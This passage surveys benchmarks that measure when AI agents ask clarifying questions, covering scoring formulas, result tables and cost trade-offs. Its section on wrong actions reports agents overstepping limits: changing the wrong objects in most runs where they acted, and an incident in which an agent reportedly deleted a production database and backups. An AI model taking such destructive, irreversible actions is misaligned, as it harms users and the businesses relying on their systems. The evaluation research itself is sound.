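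*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) separates the stages further, in tasks where agents write software or database queries. Annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks. Some are missing values, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as quick. Others are ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. The agent can ask questions of a language model that plays a colleague and supplies a missing fact only if the question targets one of the gaps.

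The team kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, so lucky guesses can't account for much of the score. They also required at least one model to solve nearly 90% of the tasks when it had all the facts. The table shows pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database queries, all facts given | Database queries, must ask | Software, all facts given | Software, must ask |
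|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The models often failed to notice the gaps. In the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about 22.7% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61.2%. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Many gaps become visible only after the work has started. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description and ask questions but couldn't look at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A test that allows questions only at the start would therefore miss much of a model's ability to notice gaps.

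### Measuring the questions themselves

An agent that asks about everything will find every gap, so a measure of question quality has to include some cost for asking. Key-question coverage, a measure used by Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, has no such cost. They removed goals, removed constraints or made terms vague in 750 programming problems, and had experts list what an agent would need to find out. Coverage is

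$$\text{KQC} = \frac{|C|}{|K|},$$

where $K$ is the set of things the agent needs to ask about and $C$ the subset it did ask about. They write that the measure discourages excessive questions, but nothing in the formula does so. An agent that asks two useful questions and 20 useless ones gets the same coverage as one that asks only the two useful ones.

Efficiency is scored separately, as the average turn on which the agent obtained each missing constraint. This average leaves out constraints the agent never obtained, so an agent that gets one of five constraints in turn 1 and then starts coding scores 1, the best possible. Aider, a coding tool running on GPT-5, averaged 1.58 turns but recovered only 39.6% of the constraints, while Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1.90 turns and recovered 93.0%.

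A combined measure, efficiency-adjusted recall, corrects this by giving no credit for constraints the agent never obtains and less credit for those it obtains late:

$$\text{EAR} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in R} \frac{1}{\log_2(t_p + 1)}.$$

Here $P$ is the set of missing constraints, $R$ the subset the agent obtained, and $t_p$ the turn on which it obtained constraint $p$. A constraint earns 1 point if the agent obtains it on turn 1, about 0.63 on turn 2 and 0.5 on turn 3, so the agent that got one of five constraints would score 0.2. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 0.605 and Aider 0.290. The published scores are approximations that seem to be calculated from each model's average number of turns, not from the individual constraints.

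Counting turns favours long questionnaires. An agent that puts ten questions into its opening message can score 1, although the user has to read and answer all ten. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5-Coder, which had the best combined score, tended to group its questions, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one thing before it identified the next thing it needed. Grouping is usually better when the agent can foresee what it needs, but a user on a phone may find two short questions easier to answer than one long list.

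Trinh and colleagues count questions instead of turns. Their measure, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In their example, an agent asks 50 questions, four of which are relevant, and finds four of five gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision 8%, so its score is $2 \times 0.08 \times 0.8 / 0.88 = 14.5\%$. The formula doesn't fully penalize repetition, though, because a question about a gap that the colleague has already filled still counts as relevant.

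A better Ask-F1 also doesn't guarantee more completed tasks. On the software tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest Ask-F1 (41.1%) but solved 5.3% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest (29.9%) and solved 9.4%. Claude's questions were less precise, but precision doesn't affect whether the code works.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts three kinds of annoyance separately. In the sales example, suppose the user wants the fiscal quarter and doesn't care about anything else. If the assistant reports 40,000 without asking and the user has to correct it, that counts as an incorrect assumption. Asking "calendar or fiscal?" again after the user has replied counts as a repeated question, and asking about currency counts as an irrelevant question.

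Irrelevant questions cost less early on. Each one adds

$$\frac{1}{I^{\,1 - r/n}}$$

to the total, where $I$ is the number of sensible readings of the request, $n$ the number of details that separate them, and $r$ the number already settled. With two readings and one detail, a question about currency costs half a point before the user says "fiscal" and a full point afterwards. This makes sense, since the assistant has less excuse for an irrelevant question once the request is clear.

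Dutta and colleagues compared several instructions for GPT-5.4. The table shows results on AmbigQA's general-knowledge questions and on requests for charts. The figures for the three kinds of annoyance are averages per conversation, and a clean conversation has none of them.

| Task and instruction | Accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
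|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no guidance | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Questions, ask if ambiguous | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Questions, refined prompt | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| Charts, no guidance | 69.5% | 1.83 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.9% |
| Charts, ask if ambiguous | 70.1% | 2.30 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
| Charts, refined prompt | 69.3% | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.0% |

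On the general-knowledge questions, telling the model to ask whenever it detected ambiguity cut wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but it also more than doubled conversation length and did not make the final answers more accurate. On charts, where there are fewer things to ask about, the same instruction helped more than it hurt. The refined prompt gave the most clean conversations on every task, but the team wrote it after studying 600 conversations on the same benchmarks, so it may do less well elsewhere.

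Dutta and colleagues treat several answers in one reply as several assumptions, so reporting both sales figures with labels earns no credit here either.

All of these counts depend on a list of what the assistant should ask about. Without one, evaluators can have a judge rate the questions. In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2025) gave an LLM judge the user's full intended request and had it rate the relevance and completeness of an assistant's questions. They also counted turns. Their supply-chain requests distinguish necessary details from optional ones. For example, "What is the forecast?" needs a date, but the product is optional because the user may want the total for all products. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played the assistant, the user and the judge, so its judgments may favour its own way of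 asking. In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4.1's ratings of clarifying questions correlated with human ratings at 0.658, which is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to settle close comparisons.

### Estimating what a question is worth

If a benchmark never answers an agent's questions, it can still estimate how much the answers would have helped. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that asked a question with the average result of the same model, in the same harness, on the fully specified version of the task. For a single run,

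$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)J + CF,$$

where $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded, $C$ is 1 if it asked for clarification, and $F$ is the average success with full information. A run that asked nothing keeps its own result. The table shows what this does to success rates.

| What the request lacked | Observed | Estimated, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
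| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restriction ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restriction missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The gain was largest when the goal was missing altogether. A missing restriction is much harder to ask about, because nothing in the request suggests that it exists. The rate of asking also varied by harness, with agents running in NullClaw asking in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses.

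This method needs no simulated user, which removes a source of error, but it probably overestimates the gains. It assumes that any request for clarification restores all the missing information, so a question about currency would earn the same credit as a question about the quarter. It also assumes that the agent then performs as if it had known everything from the start. Su and Healey measured low accuracy after clarification, which suggests that this second assumption is also too optimistic. The estimates show which gaps agents notice and give a rough upper limit on how much the answers might help.

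Another approach is to decide in advance whether a question is worth its cost. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that imagines several things the user might mean, estimates how well it would do after asking and after acting immediately, and asks only if

$$V^{\text{ask}} > V^{\text{act}}.$$

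Both values include the cost to the user of reading and writing messages.

In a simplified version of the sales example, a correct figure scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Assume that the user's reply always makes clear which quarter they mean. If the two quarters are equally likely, asking has an expected score of 0.9 and guessing 0.5, so the assistant should ask. If the user means the fiscal quarter 95% of the time, giving the fiscal figure without asking has an expected score of 0.95, so the assistant should do that.

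The result changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose a correction, like a question, lowers the score by 0.1. With two equally likely quarters, guessing leads to a correction half the time and scores 0.95 on average, better than asking. This holds only if the user notices the mistake and it does no lasting harm. If a harmful wrong guess scores −10, guessing averages only $0.95 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.45$ even when the assistant is 95% sure, so it should ask.

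Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turn the same trade-off into a score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{correctness} - \alpha \times \text{effort},$$

where effort is the number of questions and corrections. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one more question has to raise correctness by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be worth asking. Their assistant had the best adjusted score for most values of $\alpha$ in tests with Llama 3.1 8B. When users could correct answers, it was the only method tested that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason didn't have the same effect. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions.

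The score makes the trade-off explicit, so readers can choose their own $\alpha$. Its weakness is that it counts a correction the same as a question. That may be right when the user is correcting a fact in a chat, but if an agent has already deleted a file, a correction may come too late.

### Wrong actions and needless questions

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes of this kind in maintaining software systems, where agents delete old files, roll back releases or change access settings. They wrote 69 tasks based on documented incidents and known tool behaviour. Each task had 32 wordings that varied how clearly the request stated the action, the object and the possible consequences, while the environment and the correct action stayed the same. The agents could act without human approval, and a program compared the environment before and after each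 run.

The agents changed something they shouldn't have or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. Vague references such as "the old one" were the main cause of changes to the wrong object. The agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect other people or be impossible to undo. Only one of the 32 wordings was fully explicit, so these rates don't show how often agents go wrong in everyday use. The results are still worrying, because agents should be most cautious when a mistake is irreversible.

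Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS in which an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the company's production database and backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them. A check of the test system's final state would not have detected the deletion.

Requiring a question before every action wouldn't solve the problem. Ji and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. If people get used to clicking yes, they are less likely to notice the one request they should have refused. Needless questions therefore waste users' time and make the important questions less effective.

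Benchmarks can over-reward asking. In the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, the right choice is generally to answer if the user has replied precisely or refuses to say more, and to keep asking after the other four kinds of reply. If that were always so, a model that asked every time would average 67%, a higher score than two of the ten tested models achieved. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 72.4%, but it answered only 48.7% of the time after a precise reply and 14.5% of the time after a refusal. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after 96.6% of precise replies but kept asking after only 36.5% of vague ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, but several of the larger models also kept asking after users had given them the information they needed.

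The matched pairs from BFCL avoid this problem, since always asking scores 50. But they give equal weight to complete and incomplete requests, which is a choice about costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that lack necessary information, and let a wrong action cost $\lambda$ times as much as a needless question. With $a$ and $h$ as before, the average cost per request is

$$(1 - \pi)(1 - a) + \pi\lambda(1 - h).$$

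Suppose a fifth of requests are incomplete, roughly the share suggested by the studies of chat logs described earlier. If a needless question and a wrong action count as equally bad, GPT-5.4's error rate is $0.8 \times 0.166 + 0.2 \times 0.220 = 0.177$, and Gemma 4 31B's is $0.8 \times 0.022 + 0.2 \times 0.408 = 0.099$. Gemma is better, although its decision accuracy is lower, because it rarely asks needless questions and most requests are complete. GPT-5.4 is better only if a wrong action is more than about three times as bad as a needless question.

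A threefold penalty for acting without the necessary information is too high for a sales figure that the user can check at a glance, and far too low for placing a share order or deleting a database. No single weighting suits both cases, so a benchmark should report how often a system acts without the information it needs and how often it hesitates when it has everything. Evaluators can then weight the two errors to suit their own setting.
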